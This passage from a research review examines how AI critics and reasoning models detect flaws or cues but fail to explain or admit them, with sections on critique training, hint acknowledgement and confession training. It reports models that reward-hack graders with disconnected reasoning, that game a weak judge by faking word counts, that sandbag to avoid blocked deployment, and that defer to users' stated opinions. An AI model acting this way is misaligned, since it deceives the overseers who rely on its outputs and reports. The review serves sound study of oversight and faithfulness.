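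### Whether "will not" requires an intention

Researchers can define a model as unwilling to report a cue if its reports change with the incentives while its detection stays the same. This definition does not require the model to intend anything. Donnelly and colleagues' definition of unspoken awareness requires an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not lead the model to acknowledge it. It also leaves open why the model does not do so.

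*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the right answer, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes. It would be wrong to call these models unable, because their knowledge stayed the same when their answers changed. But calling them unwilling would stretch the term, because they had no incentive to answer wrongly, only a trained association with a word.

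A model can also stop mentioning what it detects without having a reason to hide it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi predicts that future models will recognize tests more often but mention them less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because recognition will be so immediate that they no longer need to reason about it.

Internal evidence can sometimes make it seem less likely that a model intended to deceive. In one of Anthropic's tests, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features indicated that it had worked out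 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own result.

The definition by incentives is usually enough for choosing a remedy, since it implies that changing the incentives may produce fuller reports. Intention matters more for predicting what a model will do in new situations. A trained habit of silence should be strongest in situations that resemble the training, while a model that withheld information for a purpose might do so wherever disclosure threatened that purpose, including in tests meant to reveal it. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the same question each time and vary only the stated consequence of answering it, using consequences that did not appear in the model's training. If the silence were a habit, there would be little reason to expect the reports to change with the consequences.

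## Narrowing the gap and checking that it has narrowed

Developers can reward a critic for better critiques, but the result depends on what the reward measures. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with 3 and 7 billion parameters to review solutions to math problems. A separate solver, kept fixed during training, wrote each solution and revised it after reading the critique.

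The researchers first rewarded the critic only for the outcome of the revision. When they rewarded any correct revised answer, the critic became too cautious. It stopped the solver from spoiling correct solutions but helped it repair few wrong ones. When they rewarded repairing a wrong solution five times as much as preserving a correct one, the critic became too aggressive and led the solver to spoil more correct solutions. Either way, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution and worse at judging the other.

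Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revised answers, but still gives a smaller reward for correct verdicts and penalizes the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH, a set of competition problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

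| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts, MATH | Correct revised answers, MATH | Correct verdicts, AQuA | Correct revised answers, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% | 62.0% | 46.5% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Both stages, no verdict terms in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |
| Both stages in full | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |

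Without a critic, the solver got 36.9 percent of the MATH problems and 50.0 percent of the AQuA problems right, so the critic that had only imitated examples made the solver worse on AQuA. The third row shows that, on AQuA, rewarding helpfulness alone in the second stage cancelled the whole improvement in detection from the first stage.

These figures don't show whether the critic now explains more of what it detects. A solver can reach the right answer because the critique prompted it to start again, even if the critique named the wrong step. On MATH, detection also improved more than the revised answers did, so the gap between detection and explanation could have widened while both abilities improved.

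#### A better critic or a stricter one

*Stepwise Think-Critique* trains a single model to solve a problem and judge each of its own steps. When training included a reward for critiques, the model rejected 42.6 percent of its wrong answers, up from 21.2 percent without the reward, and accepted 89.8 percent of its right ones, down from 95.7 percent.

The detection rate doubled, but sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.92 to 1.08. At the new false-alarm rate, a model with the old sensitivity would have caught about 36 percent of the errors, so roughly 15 of the 21 extra points could come from a lower cutoff for rejecting answers. This calculation is approximate because the rates are averages over five benchmarks and each version judged its own answers. A lower cutoff may still be useful in a model that used to approve almost everything, but developers could have got much of the improvement in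 detection without teaching the model to recognize more errors.

The reward also depends only on the label at the end of the last critique, "correct" or "incorrect", and not on the justification. In one failure, the model converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million and approved the step.

#### Rewarding the content

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward what the critique says. Their critics compare two responses and choose the better one. Of the 60,000 comparisons used for training, 12,000 came with critiques written by people and the rest recorded only which response was better. From the human critiques, one helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another checks the critic's text and marks each point as covered correctly (m points), missing (u) or misstated (e). The critique's score is

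2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6 / 9, or 0.67. A misstatement counts twice as much as an omission, which discourages the critic from guessing. The critic receives this score only when its verdict is correct, because otherwise it might learn to write good critiques that are unrelated to its verdict.

When the researchers added the reward for content to Gemma 3 12B's training, the share of the critic's correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques fell from 25.8 to 17.1 percent. Accuracy on the same benchmark hardly differed (76.7 and 77.7 percent), so the drop is fairly good evidence of better explanation. But an AI judge compared the critiques with human ones, and even the better critic scored only 19.4 out of 100 for agreement with people, up from 15.0.

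Imitating the human critiques directly was less reliable. It raised Gemma's average over seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 65.2 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 62.9 to 61.4.

A critic trained this way learns which points people consider important, and it may mention them even if they didn't affect its verdict. The Plymouth doctors made that mistake when they listed standard risk factors they had barely used. Critiques can therefore become more valid and more useful to a reader without explaining any better why the critic reached its verdict.

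#### Stock answers and persuasion

Critics also learn whatever shortcuts their training data allow. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, had a small model write critiques by comparing each solution with the correct one, and kept only critiques that reached the right verdict. Most of these were of wrong solutions, and a critic trained on this unbalanced set by reinforcement learning tended to call every solution false. They had to balance correct and wrong solutions to prevent this.

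More worryingly, a critic might learn to satisfy the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned to write "convincing but disconnected" reasoning steps when a reward model graded each step. The steps looked sound to the grader but had no bearing on the final answer. The same problem can arise whenever the reward for a critique depends on a model's impression of it. A grader with an answer key is harder to fool.

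### Training models to admit what influenced them

Training a model to state the cue behind its own decision is different from training it to describe flaws in someone's answer. Researchers have mostly used planted hints for this, since they know when a hint has changed an answer. Earlier results give some reason to expect the training to work. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted better than its size how often it acknowledged hints.

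Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected cases in which a hint had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning to acknowledge the hint, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the edited texts, which covered two kinds of hint. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that reinforced following hints to wrong answers. This stage included five kinds of hint that were not used in the fine-tuning, and the table gives the results for those five.

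| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Hints acknowledged before it | Hints acknowledged after it | Responses that silently followed a hint after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to acknowledge hints | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the hints almost every time. The model trained to ignore hints had looked best before reinforcement learning, when only 2.5 percent of its responses followed a hint without acknowledging it, but the faulty reward completely undid this. The model trained to acknowledge hints kept doing so because the reward gave it no incentive to stop.

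However, the admissions became less informative. After fine-tuning, many included both the hinted answer and the one the model's own analysis supported. By the end of reinforcement learning, most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which leaves out what the model would have answered without the hint.

They also became less selective. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the model acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer, and how often it doesn't mention one that had no influence. It rose from 68 to 77 percent during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57 percent as the model came to acknowledge a hint almost every time. If the model was acknowledging 94 percent of the hints that influenced it at that point, it was also acknowledging about 80 percent of those that didn't. Turpin and colleagues point out that always acknowledging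 the hint is the best policy in their setting, where nearly every hint works. In ordinary use, the same behavior would overwhelm a monitor with false alarms.

Some of the apparent false admissions may be true. On a question without a hint, the model wrote that it was biased toward one of the first options. It might have invented this, or it might have learned to report a real effect of position, which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never did. Reordering the options would show whether position affected its answer.

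#### Rewarding accurate predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built a check for false admissions into the reward. A second model read the question with the hint, the first model's reasoning and its answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. The reasoning earned a reward if the prediction was right, so it had to mention a hint that changed the answer and could not attribute the answer to a hint that made no difference. When the reasoning failed this test, the first model rewrote it to state the hint's influence openly and was then trained on the successful rewrites.

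In one example, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving for the morning, and the prompt added that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and argued that the offense was minor. After training, it still answered no, but it called the act inconsiderate and said it would normally answer yes but would adjust its answer to the user's opinion. The method teaches a model to disclose that it is deferring to the user, but doesn't teach it to stop.

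On a set of logic problems, the share of influential hints that a reader could identify from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Rewriting worked about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone and carried over better to new kinds of hint. The average length of the reasoning stayed almost the same with rewriting, going from 137 words to 133, but rose to 187 with reinforcement learning. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less than training.

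The method helped little with hints that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts combine the detection rate and the rate of correctly ignored hints into one score out of 100. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 on hints toward an answer but only from 53 to 57 on hints away from one. Training on hints also didn't transfer to other changes to a question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to disclose a professor's opinion will also disclose that an applicant's religion affected a loan decision.

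*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that the relevant information has to pass through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. In principle, this would make the reasoning a cause of the answer, whereas a trained admission only reports one.

#### Confessions

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI describes training a model to complete its task and then write a confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether the answer did so. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so a model that cheated keeps whatever reward it got for the task and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

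A model could also deceive the judge of its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10 percent of the time and cheating passes 50 percent of the time, so the model gets more reward on average by cheating. In its confession, however, the model can point to the line where it cheated, and the judge can check that admission much more easily than it could search the whole program for faults. The model gets more reward for confessing honestly as long as an honest confession convinces the judge more often than a lie would.

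They tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge, one bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at noticing violations in its answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising and approached 100 percent.

Confessions reveal what a model did wrong better than they reveal why. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, the trained model seemed to confess less fully than before. In most of the cases that Barak and colleagues inspected, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't mention its reason, which was that a high score would have prevented its deployment. In their comparison, a monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of hints and similar cues from confessions than from the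 chain of thought. Models also confessed less reliably when they had failed through real confusion, as one would expect if they hadn't detected the fault. A confession with a fixed format also may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### Letting another method name the cue

Rewarding a model for honesty won't help if it has no words for a cue, but researchers may be able to extract the cue themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and does not use language.

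"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" describes a search for directions in AlphaZero's internal states that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. The search favored directions that involved as few internal features as possible. The researchers then kept only concepts that passed two filters. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and it had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept could learn from it and do better on a related task.

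The last step was to teach the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters by showing them positions that exemplified each one, along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying such examples, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often. Some of the improvement could come from ordinary practice, since the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of only four players.

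Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalize from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words or invent new vocabulary. The grandmasters learned to detect good moves and were left to explain them on their own. This approach would help an overseer who wants to recognize the same flaws as a critic, but it requires experts who are already close to understanding those flaws. A natural language autoencoder is designed to produce the missing description, though it may include false details.

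Other methods describe the cues that human raters reward. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose short principles that could explain a set of human choices between responses, then tests whether a model given only those principles can reproduce the choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues extract features from the responses automatically and estimate which of them predict the raters' choices. They found that users of one popular comparison site tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Their method is a form of policy capturing that doesn't need a list of cues prepared in advance. Because it only shows which features predict the choices, researchers still have to edit a feature to confirm that it affects them.

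### Showing judges their own weights

Judgment researchers developed a more direct remedy, cognitive feedback, which shows people an analysis of how they make decisions. It can include the weights captured from their own decisions, the weights that would best predict the facts, or both. Telling people only the right answer after each case often helps little when the cues are unreliable, because they can be right with a bad policy or wrong with a good one.

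Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the experiments in 1989. Feedback improved people's judgments, but most of the benefit seemed to come from information about how the cues relate to the facts. Showing people their own weights added little. This makes sense under the lens model, since a doctor who learns that family history has a weight of 0.06 in her decisions still doesn't know whether it should be higher.

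Showing judges their own weights gives them the information they lack for self-insight, but the benefit is hard to test because anyone who has just seen their weights can repeat them. To show better insight, judges would have to describe their weights accurately in a different kind of decision, or notice when their policy had changed.

No one appears to have published a full test of cognitive feedback on language models, but several studies have tried parts of it. Weller and Barkett gave models information about the task, and Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own record, both with limited success. Plunkett and colleagues had more success by training models on accurate reports of their weights. Showing a model its measured weights in the prompt would be an easy experiment. But if the purpose is only to inform a user, the developer could publish the measured weights without involving the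 model.

### When explaining does harm

Asking for reasons can make the judgment worse. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Of those who then described the robber's face, 38 percent picked him out of a lineup, compared with 64 percent of those who did something else. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. A large replication project in 2014 found a smaller effect, about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description just before the lineup and 4 points when they wrote it well before.

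Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect on preferences in 1991. Students rated five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who only tasted the jams gave ratings that had an average correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people settle on reasons that are plausible and easy to state, then adjust their preferences to fit those reasons.

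*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested whether reasoning in words also harms models on tasks where deliberation harms people. A chain of thought made models worse at three kinds of task: learning a hidden grammar from examples, recognizing faces, and learning categories with exceptions. In the grammar task, o1-preview, which always reasons first, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. On three other kinds of task that deliberation makes harder for people, the models did not show the same consistent decline. These models are now about two years old, so the result is better evidence of which tasks carry a risk than of how large that risk is today.

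In mathematics, writing explanations seems to do little harm to a model's accuracy once it has learned how. Fine-tuning on critiques lowered the average accuracy of the *Stepwise Think-Critique* model from 41.2 to 39.1 percent, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.4 percent with critiques switched on and 48.5 percent with them off. Training models to admit what influenced their answers also lowered accuracy slightly. Hase and Potts report that accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. When Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to acknowledge hints, its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 73 to 70 percent.

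Math errors are easy to put into words, but an impression that a text is machine-written may rest on many slight cues. For impressions like this, researchers can ask for the verdict first and the critique afterwards in a separate context, so that the critique can't distort the verdict. But reasoning first greatly improved the verdicts of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, so it is worth measuring detection both ways before choosing.

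### A checklist

A training method can close the gap by making detection worse. Suppose researchers train the critic from the earlier examples in two different ways and test each version on 100 flawed and 100 sound answers.

| | Flawed answers flagged | Flagged with a real flaw named | Share explained | Sound answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 52 | 65% | 30 | 1.37 |
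| After training A | 55 | 50 | 91% | 20 | 0.97 |
| After training B | 80 | 70 | 88% | 30 | 1.37 |

Training A gives the higher share of explained flaws, but the critic now names fewer flaws than before and is worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones. It has stopped flagging the cases that it found hard to explain. Only training B made the critic more informative. The CD gap can shrink for the same reason, because it falls whenever verdicts get worse and critiques don't. Researchers who report that a gap has narrowed should therefore make four checks:

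1. Detection has not fallen. They should measure it with graded scores, before and after training and on the same answers, so that a change in the cutoff doesn't look like a change in ability.
2. The critiques are valid on new cases. These should include kinds of flaw and sources of text that the training did not cover, and the graders should have an answer key or a way to test each objection. Researchers should also look for repeated wording, since a critic that has learned a stock objection will sometimes be right.
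3. The stated cue matters when they edit it. If a critic says that a summary names the wrong parent, they can correct the name and score the summary again. The flaw score should fall by more than it does after an equally small correction elsewhere. If it doesn't, the critique may be valid, but it doesn't explain the verdict.
4. They have counted false critiques of sound answers. The same applies to admissions, which researchers should also collect in cases where the cue had no effect. The number of cases matters here: a critic that raises no false objection to 100 sound answers could still have a true rate of about 3 percent, which would mean 30,000 false objections in a million reviews.
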